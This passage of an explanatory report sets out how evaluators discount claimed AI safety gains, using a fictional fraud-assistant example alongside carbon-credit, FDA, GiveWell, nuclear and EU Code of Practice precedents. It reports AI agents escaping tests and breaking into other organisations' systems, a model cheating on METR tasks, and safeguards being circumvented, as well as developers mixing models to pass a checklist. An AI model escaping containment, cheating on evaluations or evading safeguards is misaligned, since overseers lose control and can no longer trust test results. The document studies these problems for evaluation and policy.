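Verra has since introduced a new method, VM0048, in which it sets the baselines itself using maps of deforestation risk. Fontes, Silva and Platts, who work for another ratings firm, BeZero, analysed provisional maps for four Brazilian states and expect projects there to receive substantially fewer credits. The method had not produced any credits by April 2026, two and a half years after its release.

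Verra also allows methods that compare a project with matched controls and update the controls at least every five years. This comparison resembles the staged release suggested for the fraud assistant, which keeps some users on the old version for a few weeks.

### Medicine: how much of an old drug's effect to assume

When doctors already have a drug that prevents deaths, researchers can't ethically give some patients a placebo to test a new one. They can instead run a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether the new drug is at most a set margin worse than the old one. Without a placebo group, the trial can't measure whether the old drug worked in these patients. If it didn't, a new drug that performs equally well may be useless too.

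The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore has to assume an effect for the old drug. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) defines two quantities. M1 is the effect the old drug can safely be assumed to have, usually the lower end of the 95% interval from past placebo-controlled trials. M2 is the largest part of that effect doctors would accept losing.

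FDA illustrates this with reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. The older drug was streptokinase. Pooled results from placebo-controlled trials showed that streptokinase lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower limit of 2.1, so M1 was 2.1. Any replacement had to preserve at least half of this benefit. The margin was therefore

M2 = 2.1 × 0.5 = 1.05 percentage points.

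The trial ruled out an increase in deaths of this size, and FDA approved reteplase.

The best estimate was that streptokinase would save about 26 of every 1,000 patients. The FDA assumed only 21 and allowed reteplase to save up to 10.5 fewer. In the worst case this margin allows, reteplase would still save 10.5 more patients than a placebo, or about 40% of the best estimate for streptokinase. If the trial had shown only that reteplase saved at most 15 fewer patients than streptokinase, reteplase would still have appeared better than a placebo, because 15 is below 21. But the trial would not have shown that reteplase preserved half the benefit.

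This method uses the lower end of the range for the old drug's effect and a cautious limit for the new trial's result. For the fraud assistant, being cautious twice cut the credited gain from 29% to 22%. The FDA acknowledges that this is conservative. The method is equivalent to adding the standard errors of the past trials and the new trial instead of combining them properly, which makes the margin for error up to 41% wider.

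FDA's reason for the extra width is that the old drug may work less well now than it did in the past trials, which no standard error captures. An evaluator of AI systems could also multiply two lower ends to allow for an unmeasured doubt, as long as they say what that doubt is.

### When the old effect may not persist

FDA's "constancy assumption" is that the old drug still works as well as it did in past trials. This can be false even if those trials were excellent. For example, ACE inhibitors repeatedly reduced deaths from heart failure when added to the standard drugs of the time. Patients now also take newer drugs, and nobody knows whether ACE inhibitors have the same effect alongside them. FDA says a non-inferiority trial may not be justified if treatment has changed a lot.

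It is also wary of using such trials for depression, pain and several other conditions, because even well-run studies often fail to distinguish an effective drug from a placebo. In these cases, researchers might find no difference between two drugs simply because the study could not detect one.

Carelessness has a similar effect. If patients skip doses or doctors measure the results badly, the two drugs will look more alike than they are. This makes a good drug more likely to fail a placebo-controlled trial, but a bad drug more likely to pass a non-inferiority trial. A developer that replaces its misuse filter with a cheaper one and reports "no increase in violations" could benefit from an unreliable judge in the same way.

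EFSPI, a European federation of drug industry statisticians, objected to the second part of the rule in its comments on FDA's 2010 draft. It called the choice of how much effect to preserve subjective and often poorly understood. It argued that ruling out M1 should be enough, because a placebo-controlled trial only has to show an effect above zero. According to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, FDA did not redefine M2 in the final version.

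EFSPI is right that the figure of one half doesn't come from a calculation, but FDA has a sound reason for setting a figure like this. Researchers avoid using a placebo because patients given one would lose an important benefit, so it would make little sense to approve a drug that loses most of that benefit.

The FDA can at least base M1 on trials in which researchers counted deaths with and without the drug. The non-inferiority trials don't add to this evidence because they have no placebo group, so researchers can't use them to check how often the assumption of a constant effect was wrong.

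### Charity: GiveWell's discounts for deworming

GiveWell, an American organisation that recommends charities, has long had to decide how much to credit a trial in Kenya in which children treated for parasitic worms went on to have higher incomes as adults. *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay* pools three follow-up surveys and puts the effect at 0.109 on the natural logarithm of income, or roughly 11%.

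GiveWell doubts that the true effect was so large, because there is little other high-quality evidence that deworming raises incomes. Before considering the trial, it would have expected an effect of about 1%, and the trial raises its best guess only to about 1.4%. GiveWell therefore multiplies the measured effect by a "replicability adjustment" of 0.13.

GiveWell describes its reasoning as informal, but the shrinkage formula shows how much weight it implicitly gives the trial:

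w = (1.4 − 1) / (10.9 − 1) ≈ 0.04.

The result therefore depends mostly on the prior belief. If GiveWell had started from 2% and given the trial the same weight, its best guess would have been about 2.4% and its adjustment 0.22, making deworming look almost 70% more valuable.

GiveWell also adjusts for transfer to new settings. Worm infections were unusually common during the Kenyan trial, partly because of El Niño, so treatment could do more good there than it would elsewhere. GiveWell compares the infections in each programme with those in the trial, accounting for worm species and infection intensity, and multiplies the benefit by the result. This is a transfer factor like the 0.7 for the fraud assistant, except that it is based on measurements in both places.

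In a blog post, GiveWell (2017) described reducing the measured benefit by roughly a factor of ten for lower worm burdens and by another factor of ten for more subjective reasons. Together, these discounts would leave about 1% of the benefit.

Critics nevertheless found that GiveWell was still crediting deworming with too much benefit. GiveWell had assumed that the income gain lasts for 40 years without shrinking. Happier Lives Institute's *Deworming and decay* found that the gain in the trial's data fell by about 12% a year, a rate that removes almost three quarters of it in ten years. The institute calculated that this decline would cut the total benefit by 60% and push nearly all the recommended deworming charities below GiveWell's bar for funding, which is ten times the cost-effectiveness of giving poor people cash.

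In *Economic losers*, Lewit-Mendes, Joshi and colleagues estimated the value of deworming at 6 to 10 times that of cash, compared with GiveWell's 12 to 19. Their estimate was lower mainly because some dewormed children may earn more as adults at the expense of other workers. A similar doubt applies to the fraud assistant, since a scammer it turns away may use another company's assistant.

The 13% adjustment covers whether the trial's result was real, and the worm burden adjustment covers whether it would occur elsewhere. Neither covers how long the benefit lasts or who loses from it. Evaluators can easily make the same mistake, because a large discount feels cautious even if it leaves out an important error. The critics could find these errors because GiveWell published its estimates and reasoning.

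GiveWell has dropped four deworming programmes, according to Devex's *GiveWell drops four deworming programs*, but this is little evidence of whether the 13% figure was right. To test it, researchers would need to follow children from other deworming trials into adulthood and measure their incomes.

### Nuclear safety: a limit on what anyone may claim

Nuclear regulators limit how reliable a plant's operator may claim its software to be. They express reliability as the probability that a system fails when it has to act, for example to shut down a reactor. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, starts from a default of 3 in 10. Operators can claim a lower probability only with a robust justification, and the limits depend on how important the system is:

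| Class of system | Failure probability initially acceptable | Lowest claim with strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most important) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |

ONR considers one failure in 10,000 demands the lowest failure rate that current techniques can justify for any single computer-based safety system. Testing alone could in principle support this figure. A system that failed once in 10,000 demands would have only about a 1% chance of passing 46,000 independent tests, so passing them all gives 99% confidence that the true rate is no higher. By the same arithmetic, 4.6 million tests without a failure would support a claim of one in a million, but ONR doesn't accept such claims because the arithmetic holds only under conditions that are hard to guarantee.

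The tests must be independent and reflect the demands the system will face, in the right proportions, and the checker must notice every failure. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the tests omit a type of emergency that makes up 1% of real demands and on which the software always fails. This possibility alone adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 10,000 to the expected probability of failure, and passing more tests of the same kind won't remove it.

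Software also fails differently from hardware. Two pumps rarely break by chance at the same moment, so installing a second one helps a lot. But every copy of a program has the same faults, so an input that triggers one can make all the copies fail together. Even programs written by different teams may fail on the same inputs.

For this reason, ONR tells inspectors to be wary when operators multiply the benefits of several weak systems. *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, 2026), a common position of regulators and technical organisations from nine countries, is stricter. Under it, operators may not claim that four systems that each fail once in ten demands are together as reliable as one that fails once in 10,000.

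Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, needed protection that would fail at most once in 10 million demands. Its designers typically assumed a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 for the primary system and 1 in 10,000 for the secondary one, and multiplied them. They justified this on the grounds that the secondary system was simple hardware. According to the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, how to show that two complex computer systems fail independently remains an open question, despite significant research.

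The task force also limits how much credit operators can take from past use. Experience with a system counts only if it performed the same functions on the same kinds of input, and uncontrolled changes to the software can make the experience worthless. Many protection systems are rarely needed. If a plant had one real emergency a year, it would take about 10,000 years on average to see a failure at the lowest rate that ONR accepts.

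Experience therefore can't show whether 1 in 10,000 is the right limit. The limit is a judgement about what current evidence can support, and ONR says that better techniques could justify a lower figure. To make up for the lack of outcome data, ONR requires evidence of careful development and an independent examination of the finished software.

### What carries over to AI

The rules apply to AI better than the specific numbers in them do. Verra's experience suggests that the evaluator should choose the baseline, or at least the prompts used to measure it, before deducting anything for noise. The nuclear limit on combined claims applies directly to AI developers that multiply the success rates of several filters without testing them together.

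Medicine's rule suits developers that want to replace an existing safeguard. Suppose a filter reduced the attack success rate from 40% to 10% in earlier tests, and the lower end of the interval for this reduction was 24 percentage points. If the evaluator requires a cheaper filter to preserve half of those 24 points, its attack success rate may be at most 12 points higher than the old filter's.

AI evaluators can also run the model with no filter in a closed test, which serves as a placebo group without putting anyone at risk, something medical researchers often can't do. If attacks now succeed 12% of the time without a filter and 10% with the old one, the old filter lowers the success rate by only 2 percentage points in this test. A cheaper filter could then stay within the 12-point margin without stopping any attacks. The evaluator would have to find a more demanding test or conclude that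 the old filter no longer stops many of these attacks.

These numbers don't carry over to refusal training because they depend on each field's own evidence. The FDA could start from 2.1 points because researchers had counted deaths with and without streptokinase. GiveWell's 0.13 depends on its beliefs about deworming and one trial in Kenya. The FDA reports that relative reductions in risk tend to be more stable between groups of patients than absolute ones, but this may not hold for AI. In the earlier example, the fraud assistant's relative gain fell from 75% to 13% when scammers made 100 tries instead of one.

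Even the nuclear limit may be too generous for a chatbot. The task force says its positions still apply to artificial intelligence in nuclear plants. But a chatbot accepts almost any text and its developer may update it often, whereas a shutdown system has a narrow job and its operators control changes to it. ONR also wants tests to reflect how often different demands occur in real use, but attackers deliberately look for the demands on which a model fails.

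Above all, AI evaluators mostly lack the past outcomes they need to set a discount. They would need a record of many interventions, showing the gain each developer claimed and the gain later measured in real use. Williams and colleagues took a step towards this by comparing predicted and actual misbehaviour across three releases, but they covered one company's models and measured behaviour rather than harm.

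Suppose a regulator had such a record for 20 similar interventions, and the ratio of real to claimed gain averaged 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The 95% interval for the average would be about 0.51 to 0.69. But an evaluator has to judge the next intervention, which may be much worse than average. If the ratios are roughly normally distributed, the 95% range for a single new intervention is about 0.17 to 1.03. A cautious evaluator would credit only 17% of a claimed gain unless the developer provided evidence that its intervention was better than most.

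## Deciding and reporting under the remaining uncertainty

The fraud developer claims its new training cuts violations by 75%. The evaluator's best estimate for real use is 51%, and the credited gain is 29%. Which figure to use depends on the decision. The developer has to decide whether to keep the training in its assistant, and the bank whether the training makes the assistant safe enough to offer to anyone who visits its website.

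### Adopting an intervention and relying on it

The developer's decision depends on expected benefits and costs, so the developer needs the best estimate of the training's effect. Suppose scammers send the assistant 1,000 requests a month, and 80 a month succeeded before the training. A 51% reduction prevents about 41 of those successes. If each one costs victims £200 on average, the training saves them £8,200 a month. Suppose the training also makes the assistant refuse more honest questions, which costs other users £3,000 a month in lost time. The training is still worth keeping, as it would be with any reduction above about 19%.

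Now suppose the evaluator discovers a flaw in the test and thinks there is a 50% chance that the training does nothing in real use. The expected saving falls to £4,100 a month, which still exceeds the cost, so the developer should keep the training. But the evaluator should credit it with no gain, because any credit would have a 50% chance of being too much. Incident-reporting procedures are often in this position, because they are cheap and probably useful but nobody can measure how much they reduce the risk.

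The two decisions need different figures because mistakes have different consequences. If the training is useless, the developer wastes £3,000 a month by adopting it. The bank, by relying on it, opens the assistant to scammers it would otherwise have kept out, which leaves people worse off than if the training didn't exist.

British safety regulation has a principle that companies should make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". In practice, they have to adopt a safeguard unless its cost is out of proportion to the risk it removes. Feakins and colleagues think the principle could help with frontier AI, where the usual calculation of probability times severity can break down. If a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity seems infinite, and so does the risk. A company applying the principle can still ask which further reductions are practicable.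 But the principle doesn't settle whether to rely on the safeguards, since a company could adopt every practicable one and still have a model too dangerous to release.

An intervention can also be effective without being worth adopting. A filter that blocks every message about money would reliably stop most scams, but it would make the assistant useless to a bank.

### The fraud assistant and the 5% limit

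Suppose the bank decided in advance to offer the assistant to the public only if it could be 97.5% confident that at most 5% of scam requests get usable help. The developer has handed over its logs, which confirm the test result. Nobody measured how often the old version helped real scammers, so the bank assumes the rate was 8%, as in the test.

| Figure used | Gain | Violation rate after the training |
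|---|---|---|
| Developer's claim | 75% | 2.0% |
| Best estimate | 51% | 3.9% |
| Cautious estimate, with both uncertainties combined | 29% | 5.7% |

The bank would have to count on a gain of at least 37.5% (1 − 5/8) to meet the limit. It can count on only 29%, so it should not open the assistant to the public on this evidence.

Given the uncertainties in the test and the transfer factor, there is still almost a 90% chance that the true rate is below 5%, so the result doesn't mean that the assistant is probably too dangerous. But if the bank now lowered its required confidence to 85%, it would be fitting the standard to the result.

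The assumed starting rate of 8% matters as much as the gain. If the real rate was 5%, the old version already met the limit, and the bank doesn't need to assume the training helped. If it was 10%, the best estimate after the training would be 4.9%, leaving almost no room for error.

A safety margin is the distance that evaluators keep between the estimated risk and the acceptable limit. The best estimate of 3.9% is 1.1 percentage points below the limit, but the uncertainty requires a margin of 1.8 points (5.7 − 3.9). The bank should apply this margin only once, so it should not compare the cautious estimate with a limit that a manager has already lowered to be safe.

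### What better measurement buys

Suppose the developer finds a backup of the old version and repeats the test on both versions with 400 scam templates instead of 100. It also compares tests with real use for several earlier releases, which narrows the plausible range of the transfer factor from 0.5–0.9 to 0.6–0.8. If the measured violation rates and the central transfer factor stay the same, the better evidence has this effect (with the rates calculated from unrounded gains):

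| Evidence | Credited gain | Cautious violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original evidence | 29% | 5.7% |
| Transfer factor with half the uncertainty | 33% | 5.3% |
| Four times as many templates | 36% | 5.1% |
| Both improvements | 42% | 4.7% |

The bank can now open the assistant to the public, although the assistant itself hasn't changed. Neither improvement would have been enough alone. Even with unlimited templates, the old range for the transfer factor would have held the credited gain to 0.75 × 0.5 = 37.5%, which only just meets the limit.

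Before paying for the extra testing, the bank can't know whether the results will stay the same, but it currently believes there is roughly a 60% chance that the better evidence will clear the limit. If a public launch is worth £10,000 a month to the bank and the extra testing costs £25,000, the testing gains £6,000 a month on average and pays for itself in just over four months. It wouldn't be worth doing if the developer planned to replace the assistant after three months.

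More testing is also a waste of money if no plausible result would change the decision. With a limit of 1%, the assistant would fail even if the developer's claim of 2% were right. The developer would have to improve the safeguards instead of measuring them better.

### Staging, restricting or waiting

The bank could also open the assistant to one visitor in five and have staff read the scam requests that arrive. The limit applies to the violation rate after the training, so the bank would not need the old version or a transfer factor. If the true rate is 3.9%, staff would have to read about 1,200 independent requests to show with the same confidence that it is below 5%. A full launch might attract 1,000 scam requests a month. The trial would receive 200 of those, so collecting enough requests would take six months.

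About 47 of the 1,200 requests would succeed, or 96 if the training does nothing. A bank might accept this for small frauds it can reimburse. Nobody should gather evidence this way about a harm that could kill thousands of people. The method would also reveal little about very rare harms.

Restricting access reduces the number of attempts rather than the share that succeed. If only logged-in customers can use the assistant, scam requests might fall from 1,000 a month to 100. Even at the cautious rate of 5.7%, about six would succeed each month. A public launch that just met the 5% limit would allow 50. The restricted launch is much safer but breaks the limit, so the bank would do better to set its limit in successful scams per month.

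Waiting makes sense if better evidence will arrive without the bank's help, for example because another bank is about to finish a trial. It also makes sense if a mistake would be irreversible. But waiting could harm customers if they use a less safe assistant in the meantime, and it achieves nothing if nobody is collecting evidence. A bank that waits should therefore write down what it is waiting for and until when.

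The most sensible choice is probably to launch the fraud assistant for logged-in customers while the developer does the extra testing. The bank would get some benefit immediately and see some real scam requests before deciding whether to open it to the public.

### The safety margin in the EU Code of Practice

In the European Union, developers of the most capable models can follow a written procedure for such decisions. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission describes the code as a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the signatories, and xAI signed only the part on safety and security. That part covers models with "systemic risk", the possibility of large-scale harm. According to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, developers must always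 assess four such risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* concerns the acceptable limit. Developers have to define measurable risk tiers, based at least on what a model can do. They must then include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for doubts about the sources of risk, the assessment and the safeguards:

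| Source of doubt | The code's examples | Counterpart for the fraud assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The risk itself | The model becomes more capable after the assessment | Scammers learn new tricks after the launch |
| The assessment | Testers fail to draw out the model's full abilities, or similar assessments were inaccurate in the past | Shared templates and errors by the judge |
| The safeguards | People or the model circumvent, deactivate or subvert them | Scammers rephrase a refused request |

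The evaluator's margin of 1.8 points covers chance errors in the test and uncertainty about how far the gain carries over to real use. It does not cover changes after the launch, such as a new jailbreak spreading among scammers. To allow for these, the bank would have to widen the margin or commit to checking the assistant again.

The code gives no number for the margin, which only has to be "appropriate" for the risk. One reason a number would be hard to choose, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), is that many safeguards for frontier AI have no long record in real use. Developers also choose their own acceptable level of risk. CSET considers the requirement to do so in advance critical, because it stops them from adjusting that level when a release is due.

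An advance commitment is of little use if it is vague. Without a numerical limit, nobody can check whether a company kept a margin of 1.8 points below it. Bengio and colleagues observe that companies' safety frameworks typically have no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the updated frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes still lacked such thresholds. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the third version of Google DeepMind's framework has the company assess risk "holistically" without specifying a method.

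METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which METR does not offer as a recommendation, describes one possible measurable tier. A model reaches the tier if it can solve cyberattack challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours, succeeding half of the time. A developer could build in a margin by applying the tier's safeguards as soon as a model can do the same with four-hour challenges.

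If a risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, Measure 4.2 requires developers to reduce it before they proceed. They may have to withhold the model, restrict its use or withdraw it, then add safeguards and repeat the assessment. One possible safeguard listed in Measure 5.1 is staged access, which starts with vetted users and widens as monitoring results come in.

### What developers have to report to the AI Office

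Before releasing a model, signatories send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. Measure 7.2 requires them to justify why the risks are acceptable and give details of the safety margin. They also describe the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold, how they made the decision, and whether outside evaluators influenced it.

Measure 7.3 requires developers to provide all test results relevant to understanding the risks and to explain how they ran and scored each test. They also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the model at its full ability, which resembles the before-and-after reporting that Bowen and colleagues proposed. Developers must also describe the limitations of their safeguards. The code's example is training on bad behaviour in a way that makes later instances harder to find, a problem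 Kutasov and colleagues also warned about.

Developers must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Five samples are enough to show what a test looks like, but not to check its result. If 2% of the fraud assistant's answers are violations, five random answers have only about a 10% chance of including one. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample.

Developers have to update the report if something seriously undermines their justification, such as an incident or a change in how people use the model. For their most capable models, they must also update it at least every six months unless an exception applies, such as when the model has not changed. If they plan to change a model in a way that affects the justification, they must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

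The public will see little of this. CSET points out that developers need to publish summaries only if a model might pose more risk than those already on the EU market, and then only as far as needed to assess or reduce the risk. A bank that wants to know how large a developer's safety margin was will usually have to ask the developer.

### Enforcement so far

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. One set covered safety, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers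 are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

The Commission then turned to the incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' systems. In November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the EU's technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said both companies had reported incidents, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had sent them more questions. It had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, which limits what a duty to report can reveal.

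It is also unclear whether the AI Act covers these incidents, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that experts therefore think the Act does not apply, while a Commission official argues that it can apply if an escaped model affects the EU market. In December, unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January (Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information. Developers therefore still have no decided case showing how wide a safety margin the Commission expects.

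### Reporting a result that depends on a scoring choice

Sometimes the largest uncertainty comes from how evaluators score the answers, as in METR's estimate of the length of task that GPT-5.6 Sol can complete half of the time.

METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested using the same software. The result depended on how it treated those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% interval | What the figure describes |
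|---|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | What the model achieves within the rules |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Its success on the other attempts, with no data for several of the long tasks |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not reported | What it achieves by any means, far beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

The first row's interval of 5 to 40 hours covers only chance errors under one scoring rule. The estimates under the other two rules fall outside it, so a reader who saw only the first row could be misled about the range of possible answers.

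Each rule has a drawback. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure could understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success treats finding the hidden answer as equivalent to doing the work. METR believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so even the standard figure may partly reflect how the testers phrased the tasks.

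METR published all three figures and said which one followed its standard method. It used other evidence to conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. Readers can therefore see that this conclusion doesn't depend on how METR scored cheating.

The bank's verdict does depend on its scoring rule, which counts an answer as a violation only if it gives usable help. Suppose staff also counted general explanations of how scams work, and the larger test then showed violations falling from 10% to 4%. With the same transfer factor, the credited gain would be about 31% and the cautious violation rate 6.9%, well above the 5% limit. The bank can defend the narrower rule if it set the limit with usable help in mind, but its report should give both results.

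### A one-page report

The evaluator can put the decision and the reasons for it on one page. After the extra testing, the bank's report might look like this:

| Item | Entry for the fraud assistant |
|---|---|
| Claim | New refusal training reduces violations by 75% |
| Test | Usable help with a scam; one try per prompt; 400 templates with ten versions each; same test for the old and new assistant |
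| Gain in real use | Best estimate 52%; credited gain 42% |
| Comparison with the limit | Best estimate 3.8%; cautious estimate 4.7%; limit 5% of scam requests |
| Other scoring rules | 6.9% if general explanations of scams count as help |
| Assumptions nobody has checked | The old version helped with 8% of real scam requests; the developer did not train on the test prompts |
| Known gap | The limit counts requests, so a persistent scammer may still succeed |
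| Adopt the training? | Yes, because the expected savings exceed the cost of refusing honest questions |
| Rely on it? | Yes, for public access to this version; no, for later versions or for letting the assistant make payments |
| What would change the verdict | 25 or more violations in a monthly sample of 400 scam requests; a new jailbreak that works; proof that an assumption is false |
| Next review | After six months, and before any update or new tool |
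| Responsibility | Who evaluated, who decided, who paid, and who disagreed |

Before the launch, the bank should choose how many violations in a month will trigger a review, so that nobody can explain away a bad month. If the true rate is 3.8%, staff who read 400 random scam requests each month will find about 15 violations on average, and 25 or more in only about 1% of months. If the training stops working and the rate returns to 8%, they will find at least 25 in more than 90% of months.

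Scheduling reviews by date alone works poorly, because a developer may change its model the week after a review. In METR's example framework, the developer repeats short tests whenever the effective computing power used for training doubles, after each later phase of training, and before it gives the model new tools. The bank could require the developer to announce such changes in advance.

At the six-month review, the bank can compare the 3.8% it predicted with the rate its staff observed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that IEC 31010, an international standard on risk assessment, recommends this kind of comparison. If the observed rate is 4.5%, the assistant still meets the limit, but the rate fell by 44% instead of the predicted 52%, assuming the old rate really was 8%. The evaluator should then use a lower transfer factor for the developer's next claim.

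## How discounting changes what developers do

A discount is supposed to reward good evidence. The fraud developer's credited gain rose from 29% to 42% after it improved its measurements, and it would have had little reason to pay for that work if the bank had accepted its claim of 75%. But developers might also respond in ways the evaluator did not intend, such as submitting useless interventions that could pass by luck, neglecting whatever is hard to measure, exaggerating their claims or withholding bad results.

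Most research on how developers respond to discounting is theoretical. Economists and statisticians assume that developers maximise profit, then calculate what developers would do under a given rule. Two recent studies looked at what AI developers do in practice, but neither measured how they react to a discount.

### Useless interventions that are worth submitting

Suppose a test costs the developer £2 million and a pass is worth £100 million in sales. A developer that knows its intervention is useless can expect a profit of

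false-pass rate × £100 million − £2 million,

where the false-pass rate is the probability that an intervention with no real effect passes. Submitting it is worthwhile whenever this rate exceeds 2%. If an evaluator gives credit whenever the 95% interval for the gain lies entirely above zero, the rate is 2.5%, and each useless submission earns £0.5 million on average.

Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, show how this affects what a pass means. In their example, a drug trial costs $10 million, and the regulator approves 5% of useless drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with a useless drug would lose $5 million on average by running the trial, so it doesn't run it, and every approved drug works. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company expects to make $40 million. With the same test, and 20 useless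 drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would then be useless.

They also applied the calculation to simplified versions of the FDA's approval rules, assuming that the trials cost $50 million in total. The table shows the average profit from submitting a placebo:

| Rule for approval | Chance that a placebo passes | If approval is worth $1 billion | If it is worth $10 billion | If it is worth $100 billion |
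|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two trials, both successful | 0.06% | −$49 million | −$44 million | $13 million |
| One trial with a stricter threshold | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | $450 million |
| Two trials, either successful | 4.9% | −$1 million | $444 million | $4.9 billion |

The last rule is looser than the FDA's usual practice, though the agency did approve the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm after one successful trial and one unsuccessful one. These figures show what would be profitable, but they aren't evidence that companies submit placebos.

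Bluffing may be easier for AI developers than for drug companies, because many AI tests are cheap. If a test costs £20,000 and a pass is still worth £100 million, the false-pass rate would have to be below 0.02% to deter useless submissions. A test that strict would also reject many good interventions.

Cheap reruns cause the same problem. Suppose the first test costs £2 million and has a false-pass rate of 1%, so a single attempt loses money on average. If each further attempt costs only £20,000, a developer can make up to 20 attempts for less than £2.4 million, with an 18% chance of passing that is worth £18 million. *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (2026) models researchers in this position, who may keep drawing new estimates until another one would cost more than it could gain them.

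An evaluator who runs the tests can count the attempts and stop the developer from discarding bad results. But if the evaluator also pays for the tests, the developer can submit an intervention it doesn't expect to work at almost no cost. Evaluator-run tests therefore need a fee or a limit on submissions.

### Rewards that make bluffing unprofitable

Bates and colleagues propose replacing the single pass mark with rewards that depend on the strength of the evidence. The evaluator can offer any scale of rewards, as long as a useless product would earn no more on average than the test costs. Statisticians call the reward divided by the cost an e-value. Because a useless product's e-value averages at most 1, a high value is evidence that the product works.

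*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends this to developers that collect data gradually and stop when they like. The evaluator can pay a reward when the accumulated evidence first reaches a set level. A useless product has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever reaching a level of 10, and at most a 1 in 100 chance of reaching 100. If entry costs £2 million, the evaluator could therefore offer £10 million at the first level and another £100 million at the second. A useless product would earn at most £1 million on average from each reward. That is at most £2 million in total, so bluffing isn't profitable on average, whatever rule the developer uses to decide when to stop. A bank could apply the same idea by opening an assistant to more customers as the evidence grows.

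The guarantee fails if the developer can falsify the data or leave some out. It also depends on entry costing the developer £2 million.

Making the test stricter also deters bluffing, but it can discourage developers from submitting useful products. Suppose an effective intervention for a small market would bring in £5 million in sales if it passed a £2 million test. With a false-pass rate of 5%, it has an 80% chance of passing, so the developer expects £4 million in sales and pays for the test. If the evaluator lowers the false-pass rate to 0.1% without enlarging the test, the chance of passing falls to about 27%. Expected sales are then only £1.35 million, less than the price of the test, so the developer doesn't submit the intervention.

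*Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) includes this loss in its model and lets developers choose the size of their test. In this model, a developer whose product is worse than the existing standard always picks the smallest test allowed, so evaluators should set a minimum size. When Hossain and colleagues applied the model to public data on three categories of drug, the usual 5% threshold fitted the median revenue in those markets. This supports the threshold only if companies behave as the model assumes.

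Evaluators need not give every developer the same test. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) shows that a well-designed menu of tests can lead developers to reveal what they privately know about their products. For example, an evaluator might offer a lenient test for a high fee and a strict test for a low one. Developers that are confident in their intervention have more to gain from paying for the lenient test.

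Another option is to withdraw credit after a failure. If the £100 million arrives evenly over five years, but monitoring exposes a useless intervention after one year, a false pass is worth only £20 million. The break-even false-pass rate rises from 2% to 10%, so the evaluator can use a less strict test that more effective interventions will pass. This works for the fraud assistant, because staff who read scam requests would notice a failure within months. It does little for harms so rare that a useless safeguard could go unnoticed for decades.

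### Passing a checklist by mixing models

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, apply the theory to AI regulators who can see only a system's outputs. They ask when a regulator can design rewards that attract every developer that complies with a requirement and deter every developer that doesn't. They prove that this is possible only if mixing non-compliant systems at random always produces another non-compliant system. (The set of non-compliant results must also be closed, a technical condition.)

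A checklist can easily fail this condition. Suppose a regulator allows at most 5% violations on fraud requests and at most 5% on weapons requests:

| System | Violations on fraud requests | Violations on weapons requests | Meets both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8% | 0% | No |
| Model B | 0% | 8% | No |
| Each request goes to A or B at random | 4% | 4% | Yes |

Singh and colleagues regard this as evasion because neither model has improved. A developer could reply that its users do face a 4% violation rate, but that rate holds only for a single try. A scammer who repeats a request will soon reach Model A.

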